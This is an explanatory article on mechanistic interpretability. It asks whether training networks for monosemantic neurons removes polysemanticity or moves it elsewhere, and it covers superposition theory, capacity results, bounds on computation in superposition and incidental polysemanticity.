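# Training neural networks for monosemantic neurons: is polysemanticity eliminated or relocated?

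## Neurons, features and the question of where mixing goes

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are the network's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the activations represent and how the network computes with them. This would be much easier if every unit in a layer represented one thing, because researchers could then list what each unit represents. In practice, many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to train networks without this mixing by changing the function that produces the activations, penalizing activity, dividing layers into specialized parts, or forcing most of the connections to zero. Several of these attempts made the inspected units easier to interpret, but it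 is harder to tell whether they removed the mixing or moved it elsewhere in the network.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

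h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the residual stream to a much longer list of numbers, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and W₂ maps the result back to a vector the size of the residual stream. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are constants learned during training. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's neurons are the entries in the longer list, at the point where σ acts.

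We reserve the word "neuron" for this point because σ makes the coordinate axes matter. In a layer with two neurons, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the layer's output depends on which way the axes point. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. They give us some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons, but do not guarantee it.

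In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and putting the opposite rotation into every matrix that touches it would change the network's coordinates but not its outputs. However, Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They then trained transformers with fixed random rotations at the points where layers read from the stream or add to it. Those models performed essentially as well as the original, and the extreme values no longer lined up with the stream's coordinates.

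They tentatively blame Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one. So the stream's axes can become special as a side effect of training, even though the network does not need them to be. This limits what a count of mixed neurons can show about mixing, because the count covers the MLP layers but not the residual stream, which has no neurons in this sense.

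### Features, and neurons that respond to one or several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks whose features the researchers chose themselves, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions. They wrote with the third in mind, which defines features as the properties that get a neuron of their own in a sufficiently large network. That definition more or less assumes that mixing comes from a shortage of neurons.

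A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The best-documented monosemantic neurons are the curve detectors in image networks, which respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers assembled seven separate lines of evidence for them, and also describes a polysemantic image neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

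"Unrelated" is a human judgement. *Softmax Linear Units* concedes that a cat's paw and the front of a car might have some deep commonality, but finds it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped several things together. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing those activations also changes the model's behaviour on both concepts.

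The extra condition matters because a neuron can detect something cleanly while the network hardly depends on it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found single neurons that detect French text. To see what depended on such a neuron, the study used ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that ablating one French neuron raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

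### Polysemanticity without superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Superposition is different from polysemanticity, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A two-dimensional drawing is enough to show the difference.

Suppose a network represents two features, A and B, with two neurons. Each feature is an arrow in a plane whose horizontal axis is neuron 1's activation and whose vertical axis is neuron 2's, and the activations on any input are the sum of the arrows for the features present. If A lies along the horizontal axis and B along the vertical one, both neurons are monosemantic. If both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, A points to (0.71, 0.71) and B to (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 then goes up when A is present and down when B is, and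 neuron 2 goes up for either, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the arrows are still at right angles, so measuring along A's arrow still gives exactly how much of A is present, regardless of B. The features are no longer aligned with the neurons, but they are not in superposition, because there are still only two features in two dimensions.

Three features need three arrows, which cannot all be at right angles to one another on a flat sheet. If the arrows are spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart, a measurement along one also picks up minus one half of each other feature's value. This error is called interference. A network may still gain from the arrangement if the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues also require, as a second condition for superposition, that some decoder be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Without this condition,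 a feature compressed beyond recovery would count as represented.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they can also arise when feature directions don't line up with individual neurons, or from accidents of initialization and training in a layer with more than enough neurons for its features. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that responded to several things. Superposition can also occur without neurons, since a residual stream or a word embedding can hold more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a real language model comes from each cause.

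How to remove the mixing depends on its cause. If the features are only rotated away from the neuron axes, training could in principle rotate them back without losing anything, but no rotation can remove the mixing if there are more features than neurons.

### Repair afterwards or prevention during training

One response is to leave training unchanged and separate the features mixed together in the finished model's neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Bricken and colleagues used one to decompose the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 directions, which were easier to interpret than the neurons themselves.

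Repair cannot harm the model, because the model is already finished, but the rewritten activations only approximate the originals, and the difference between them has no interpretation. Prevention changes the architecture or the training objective so that the model's own neurons can be interpreted directly, with no second network and no uninterpreted remainder. If it worked completely, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features, and a researcher could check the whole list for anything worrying. *Toy Models* presents this possibility as valuable because it would allow claims about everything a network represents, including dangers nobody had thought to look for. It also describes a hybrid, in which training reduces superposition somewhat and a tool such as the sparse autoencoder deals with the rest.

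Preventing polysemanticity during training risks harming the model. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and their colleagues compare themselves to reverse engineers who can also design the hardware. Hardware designed to be easy to read may be slower, or its complications may have moved somewhere less convenient.

### Three things that can happen to the mixing

Suppose a researcher changes how a network trains and then finds that its neurons look cleaner. At least three different things may have happened.

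1. Elimination: each neuron responds to one feature, the mixing has not moved to another part of the network, and the network represents everything it represented before.
2. Relocation: the inspected neurons are cleaner, but the mixing continues in the same network, for instance in weak activations that nobody looked at, in another layer, or in the residual stream.
3. Loss of features: the neurons are cleaner because the network represents fewer things, and it performs worse.

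Real cases can combine these. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each responds to only one feature, they represent at most 1,000 features. If the layer previously represented 5,000 features, the network must have gained neurons, moved the other features elsewhere, or lost them. With a fixed number of neurons, training can therefore fully eliminate mixing only if the mixing did not come from superposition.

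A network that has lost features should perform worse. This is easy to produce and see in toy networks. *Toy Models* points out that penalizing the total size of the activations removes superposition but raises the loss, in effect by deleting the features that matter least. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers compare the loss of a model trained for monosemantic neurons with that of an ordinary model. The result depends on what they hold equal, since a model with more neurons need not use more computation if most of them stay idle. The comparison can also miss the loss of rare features. *Toy Models* mentions that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, who presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens. A network could forget many such people before its average loss rose noticeably, so a fair test would also include direct questions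 about rare facts.

If performance holds up, both elimination and relocation remain possible, and examining the clean neurons more closely cannot show which occurred. Researchers can instead search the weak activations, the other layers and the residual stream for features that no clean neuron accounts for. They can also delete whatever the one-feature description leaves out, for example by setting all weak activations to zero, and measure the loss again. If the loss rises sharply, the model was using the deleted part, which points to relocation. If the loss stays the same, elimination becomes more plausible, at least for that layer. Both tests need an ordinary model for comparison, because the residual stream may well have been in superposition before the intervention, in which case that mixing was not relocated.

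### How researchers measure mixing

Four measures recur in this work, and they do not all bear on the same outcome.

The oldest measure is human rating, in which people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether one description fits them all. This can make a neuron seem more monosemantic than it is if its weaker activations are mixed. Class selectivity needs labelled data, and compares a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on all the other classes, usually as the difference divided by the sum. Both measures describe only the neuron being examined, so neither can detect mixing that has moved elsewhere.

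K-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, involves training a simple classifier to detect a named concept from only the k most informative neurons and measuring how well it performs as k shrinks. If one neuron is enough, the concept is localized, although that neuron may also respond to other things. With no limit on k, the same kind of probe can show whether a concept is still present anywhere in a layer, which helps distinguish a feature that has moved from one that has been lost. The method finds only concepts that researchers have already named.

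The fourth measure is circuit size. A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour, and its size is the number of units or connections needed to preserve that behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares networks by circuit size. Because a circuit can run through the whole network, this measure might detect complications that have moved from one part to another.

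However, the result depends heavily on which coordinates one counts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output, one matrix multiplication later. They attribute the difference to the neurons having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. With a better method for choosing the units, around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Nobody had trained this model to have readable neurons, so a small circuit alone is not evidence that a training method has removed any mixing. Showing that would require comparing the trained model with an ordinary one in the same coordinates.

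## What theory says about when neurons must be shared

Whether training can give every feature its own neuron depends on how many features the network has to handle and how well it can pack them together. Theorists have studied this for two tasks. In storage, a layer holds feature values for a later step to read. In computation, which is the purpose of neurons, a layer produces new features from old ones, such as "A and B are both present". Under theorists' usual assumptions, a layer can store far more features than it can compute.

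### Storing two features in one number

The standard model of storage comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list f of d feature values into a shorter list h of n numbers and then recover it:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the vector that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) gives the dot product of h with each of these vectors. The term b is a list of learned constants, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The coordinates of h, like those of the residual stream, are not neurons.

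Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case exactly. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability p, and the layer has only one number to hold both. It gives them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then serves as the reading for feature 1, and ReLU(−h) as the reading for feature 2. Both readings are right if only one feature is present or neither is. If both are present they cancel, h is zero, and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability p². Dividing that error by the variance of a feature, p(1 − p), gives the share of the variance that the decoder fails to explain, so the share it does explain is

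R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.89 if each feature is present 10% of the time, and 0.99 if each is present 1% of the time.

A linear decoder, such as a linear probe, can only multiply h by one constant and add another, and it does much worse than a ReLU, which recovers each feature almost perfectly. The squared correlation between f₁ and h is exactly one half for every p, so a linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained however rare the features are. This happens because feature 1 is absent both when h is 0 and when h is −1, but a straight line that rises between 0 and 1 must also give different values at 0 and −1.

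The layer could instead use the number only for feature 1 and always output zero for feature 2. The expected error is then p instead of 2p², so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. (If the network outputs feature 2's average instead of zero, the threshold falls to one third.) *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives the loss of the unshared arrangement for any number of features. The n stored features add no error, but each additional feature increases the loss by the error that remains when the network outputs a constant for it.

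Sharing can also lose information, depending on which features occur together. If only one of the three features from the earlier example, whose arrows lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, is present, the ReLU sets the negative readings for the other two to zero, and recovery is exact. But if all three are present in equal amounts, their arrows sum to zero. The layer's state is then the same as for an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

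### Which features get a dimension of their own

When exactly one feature is present, with value 1, the toy model's loss splits into two sums:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Iᵢ is its importance, meaning how heavily errors on it count in the loss. The first sum shrinks as the network represents features more fully. The second sum is the interference between features. With the ReLU, interference adds nothing to the loss when two features' directions point away from each other. A negative b can cancel small positive interference, though it also weakens the outputs for features that are present. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and a linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

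Elhage and colleagues tested how sparsity and importance trade off by training networks to store two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either dropped, shared the dimension with the first, or occupied it alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were abrupt, and an exact calculation of the loss for each arrangement predicted the same kind of jump. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when features were always present. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

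Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as the division of a fixed budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 if the feature's arrow is at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 for three arrows spaced evenly in a plane and 2/5 for a pentagon. A feature with no arrow gets 0. The capacities of all the features add up to at most n, the number of dimensions.

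If the network divides its capacity optimally, no small transfer from one feature to another can lower the loss. Features that share dimensions must therefore all benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if it would benefit more than the sharing features do even at a capacity of 1, and none if it would benefit less even at 0. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because if each increase in capacity lowers the loss by more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or none.

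Scherlis and colleagues solved one case completely: a network that must output a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The outcome depends on the features' kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are usually near zero but occasionally large. If k is 3 or less, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. If k is above 3, there is a threshold λ, which depends on how many dimensions are available:

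- features with vᵢ above λ get a whole dimension
- features with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing
- features in between share

For example, a feature that takes values spread evenly around zero on a fraction p of inputs, and is zero otherwise, has a kurtosis k of 1.8/p. If it is always active, k is 1.8 and sharing never helps. If it is active on 2% of inputs, k is 90, and it can get part of a dimension with only about a forty-fifth of the importance it would need for a whole one. So when dimensions are scarce, the least important features are the ones that share them or are not represented. Scherlis and colleagues trained two-layer networks with several other activation functions and found that the same diagram predicted their behaviour reasonably well, but the threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model.

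To study neurons rather than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wf), and trained networks with ten features of declining importance and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic, so the network dropped at least five features. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons were monosemantic and the other two together encoded three more features. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. At 4% and below, each feature was represented by a different pair of neurons. The same architecture produced monosemantic neurons, polysemantic neurons or both, depending only on how often the features occurred.

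Elhage and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. The task is only to copy the features, so the hidden ReLU doesn't help, and trained networks tend to bypass it. A better test would use a task that ReLU neurons help with.

### Why a layer can store more than it can compute

One such task is to output the absolute value of every feature. The obvious method uses two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network too few neurons for this and made the features sparse, it shared neurons among features. Shi and colleagues describe one way it did this. A neuron that should raise one output also raises an unrelated one, and another neuron pushes the unrelated output below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

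A layer can store many more features than it has neurons. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into n dimensions grows exponentially with n. If only a few of d features are present at a time, storing all d takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computation has a much tighter limit. Suppose that a single network architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of q ANDs, each of a chosen pair of input features, and that only the weights determine which list it computes. The argument then comes down to counting:

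1. Two different lists are two different functions, so they need different weights.
2. The same q ANDs can come in q! orders, so there are at least q! lists. Telling them apart takes log₂(q!) bits, which grows like q log q.
3. A layer that maps n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, n² must grow at least as fast as q log q.

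The number of neurons must therefore grow at least as fast as √(q log q), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For a million ANDs, log₂(q!) is about 18.5 million bits, which a single matrix with one bit per weight could hold with about 4,300 neurons. Giving each AND its own neuron would take a million neurons. Storing the million results takes only some multiple of 20 dimensions, since log₂ of a million is about 20.

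The gap arises because a storage layer only needs its vectors to be far enough apart, and random vectors are sufficient. For computation, the weights must also specify which inputs belong to which output, and that information takes up space for every output.

The counting argument holds for any activation function, whether or not the neurons are mixed. A version of it also covers networks that make mistakes, as long as they are right on more than half of a chosen set of inputs. The proven bound is weaker if the task does not fix the order of the outputs. The bound also applies to an architecture that can compute every list, and Shi and colleagues point out that a particular function may need far fewer neurons.

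Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the limit. These compute any list of q ANDs without error, using a fixed number of layers and on the order of √q log q neurons, provided that at most two input features are present at once. Allowing v features multiplies the number of neurons needed by about v·2ᵛ log d, so the method quickly becomes useless as v grows. Some limit on the number of active features seems necessary. If a single layer could compute such lists on all inputs, sparse or not, with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which computer scientists assume when showing that certain problems have no fast algorithm.

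Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, instead studied a fixed task, computing the AND of every pair of d features. The simple method uses one monosemantic neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it activates whenever at least two members of its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a particular pair then indicates whether that pair is present. Other pairs sometimes activate some of these neurons, but these false activations mostly average out if few features are present at once.

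When each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed to keep each reading within an error of ε grows only as a power of log d, divided by ε². When the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √d/ε². Errors build up when such layers are stacked, so for deep networks Hänni and colleagues add layers in between that reduce the errors. With these, a network of width n can imitate a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) of width about n^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the framework from logic gates to many small neural networks packed into a large one.

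This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though √d neurons seems far too few to produce an output for each of about d²/2 pairs. The task is always the same, so the weights don't have to record which list of ANDs to compute. The averages taken afterwards determine the pair, and the neuron count doesn't include them.

The reduction in neurons is also asymptotic, and may not appear at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the relevant power of the logarithm, log₂⁸ d, is about 25 billion when d is a million. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the construction appears to need about one-twentieth as many neurons as a network with one neuron per pair. But keeping errors below 0.1 multiplies the construction's count by 100, through the factor 1/ε², and the monosemantic network becomes the smaller one. The exact constants could shift this comparison in either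 direction. The theorems show that sharing can greatly reduce the number of neurons in large enough networks, but not that it does so in a network of any particular size.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a suitable linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. This layer is untrained, and nothing later in the network uses the ANDs, so finding a computed feature in a layer's activations is poor evidence that the network shares neurons in order to compute it.

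### The dispute over compressed computation

A construction shows what weights could do, but training may find different weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seemed to have a trained example in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. To test a method of splitting a network's weights into parts, they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. Each of its 100 inputs was usually zero and otherwise lay between −1 and 1, and the target for each was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The network placed the inputs along fixed random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The stream carried the xᵢ terms to the output, leaving the 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

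The trained network had a lower loss than a baseline network that computes 50 of the 100 functions with one neuron each and ignores the other 50. Each neuron in the trained network contributed to several functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation instead of computation in superposition because they suspected, but could not confirm, that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

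Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. When the stream carries xᵢ to the output, it therefore also adds small amounts of the other inputs, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting for this. Working through the algebra, Bhagat and colleagues showed that training the original network is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

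y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs. The network had a second task, which nobody had intended to set.

They then varied M directly. Setting M to zero removed the advantage over the baseline for sparse inputs. Filling M with random numbers restored it, and the advantage grew with the size of those numbers up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. To test whether mixing merely helps training find a good solution to the original task, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. Its loss went straight back to the baseline's, which counts against that explanation. Weights they built by hand from M also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did, so this construction does not fully explain the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

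This is a useful warning for the study of polysemantic neurons. The network had fewer neurons than functions, its neurons were polysemantic, and it beat the best available monosemantic baseline, but its advantage did not come from computing the extra functions.

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both papers, then looked for a version of the task in which neurons are really shared. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and kept 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with each input active 2% of the time. Under the usual squared error, the network learned 50 functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When they raised each error to the fourth power instead, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect.

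The exponent matters because it determines how much a few large errors add to the loss relative to many small ones. Under squared error, one error of size 1 adds as much as 100 errors of size 0.1, and under the fourth power it adds as much as 10,000 of them. Ignoring half the functions produces a few large errors, while sharing neurons produces many small ones.

In the solution they found, each feature activates a fixed set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another, the network's largest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. Given the sets, a description with three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss, while a network that ignores half the functions had a loss 28 times as high. The outputs are about a fifth too small,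 which reduces leakage into the outputs of inactive features. The sets resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although here the features take continuous values and there is only one layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also describes the network as computing in superposition.

A bound that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts may explain why squared error leads to dedicated neurons here, when it led to sharing in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Nothing follows the output weights in this network, so 50 neurons can only produce outputs within a 50-dimensional space. When one positive feature is present at a time, the total squared error over 100 equally common features of size 1 is therefore at least 100 − 50 = 50. Computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 already achieves this minimum, so sharing neurons cannot do better. In the earlier toy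 models, a final ReLU removed negative interference, so sharing could give a lower error. The bound may also explain why mixing helped. With M added, some combinations of inputs matter more than others, and leaving out the 50 weakest adds less error than leaving out 50 equal ones. This would fit Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons aligned with about 50 leading directions of M.

### Optimal, unavoidable or learned

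Calling mixed neurons "necessary" could mean that they are the best use of a given number of neurons, that no network could do without them, or that training reliably produces them. The evidence for these three claims differs.

Whether sharing neurons is the best use of a given width depends on the objective and the architecture as well as on sparsity, as the 50-neuron network shows. Language models are trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the actual next token, rather than squared error or its fourth power, and none of these results determines which arrangement of neurons that loss favours.

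Sharing is unavoidable only if a network must keep more features than it has neurons, and none of the theorems implies that it must. Adler and Shavit's lower bound limits how much a network can gain by sharing, but a wider network could still have one neuron per feature. They argue that this is impractical because models have so many features, citing an analysis of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features and thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy-model study of the all-pairs task, also infers that models face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. But the feature count came from sparse autoencoders, and Hänni and colleagues warn that many of the features such methods find may play no part in the model's computation, since even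 random layers contain readable features that nothing uses. If a model needs far fewer features than an autoencoder finds, the case that sharing is unavoidable is weaker.

Training does not always find the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of each ten-feature network and reported the one with the lowest loss. With two hidden dimensions, gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement, such as a pentagon where two opposite pairs would have had a lower loss. But training sometimes finds intricate forms of sharing. Adler and Shavit's construction sends both inputs of an AND to the same random set of neurons, and in later work with Dan Alistarh they found this pattern in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Training can also leave several features on one neuron while other neurons are unused. In that case, neither optimality nor a shortage of neurons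 explains the mixing.

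## Mixed neurons that arise by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that training can put two features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random starting weights. If some of the mixing in real networks arises this way, changing the training might remove it without adding neurons, losing features or moving the mixing elsewhere.

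### A network with neurons to spare

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier post by the same team, gives the details. The network is a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. It copies n features through a hidden layer of m neurons, where m is at least n. There are no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the hidden activations and multiplies the total by a small constant λ. When only feature i is present, the hidden activations are simply its vector wᵢ, so the total loss is

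L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

where wᵢₖ is the weight from feature i to neuron k. The first two terms are the toy model's, without importances or biases. The first is zero when each vector has length 1, and the second when no two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart.

Giving each feature its own neuron makes both of these terms zero. So does putting two features on the same neuron with opposite signs, because the output ReLU removes the negative interference. A neuron can therefore represent zero, one or two features. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, since each feature still activates one neuron by the same amount, so the monosemantic network and the mixed one have exactly the same loss.

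Unlike the MLP layers of a language model, the hidden layer has no ReLU of its own, so its coordinates would not normally count as neurons. The L1 penalty makes the axes matter because it is lowest when each feature lies along a single axis. A ReLU on the hidden layer would erase negative activations, so two features could not share a neuron by using opposite signs. The post suggests that sharing could still be harmless for other reasons, such as when two features never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

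### How a random start becomes permanent

Each feature starts with small random weights to all m neurons. If we ignore interference and a constant factor, gradient descent changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ| − λ

The first part comes from the pressure to reproduce the feature and is proportional to the weight. The second comes from the L1 penalty and is the same for every weight. So weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero.

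This cutoff rises during training. The vector's length stays nearly constant, so growth and shrinkage must roughly balance, which keeps the cutoff close to the typical size of the remaining weights. As the smaller weights disappear, the others grow, so the cutoff rises and more weights fall below it. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. The process takes time proportional to 1/λ.

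If two features happen to start with their largest weights on the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both. Interference does little to prevent this early in training, because each feature is still spread over many neurons. It matters more once the two features share only that neuron. If their weights there have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training shrinks both weights until the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the false outputs are negative, so the output ReLU sets them to zero and training does not separate the features.

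Without the L1 penalty, any rotation of the hidden layer would work equally well, and nearly every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature. The penalty removes almost all of this mixing, but it also fixes the accidental pairings in place. Few real networks use such a penalty, but Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the activations can also cause incidental polysemanticity. The post suggests studying whether activation functions or layer normalization (which rescales a vector to a fixed size) create similar competition between neurons.

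### Counting the collisions

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with its largest weights on the same neuron, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/2m

For 256 features and 2,048 neurons, this is 32,640/2,048, or about 16 pairs. Half of these pairs should have opposite signs and survive training, which gives the post's formula of roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons, or 8 here. Sixteen features would then share 8 neurons, even though about 1,800 neurons would represent nothing.

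The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted, and the constant of one quarter was fairly accurate. The table gives the values of both formulas at several widths, the last far beyond the range of the experiments.

| Neurons (m) | Colliding pairs at the start | Polysemantic neurons after training |
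|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agreement is better than the theory guarantees. The analysis covers how each vector becomes sparse when interference is absent, but not how all three forces act together. For example, a feature that loses a neuron to another feature has to settle somewhere else, and the simple count does not account for where it goes.

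The number of pairs grows with n², so the width needed to avoid all collisions does too. The same arithmetic explains the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With m = n², the expected number of colliding pairs is about 0.5, and the chance of having none is about 61%. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 50n² neurons, or over 3 million for 256 features.

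Removing incidental polysemanticity completely by adding width therefore takes a very large number of neurons. With a million features, the formula gives fewer than one mixed neuron only above 250 billion neurons. Extra width does make mixing rarer, though. The fraction of features that share a neuron is about n/2m, so with eight neurons per feature, only one feature in 16 would share. For a million features, that is still about 31,000 polysemantic neurons.

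Since the monosemantic arrangement has the same loss, it should be easier to steer training toward it. The post proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. Each copy might then take over one of the two features, but the post does not test this.

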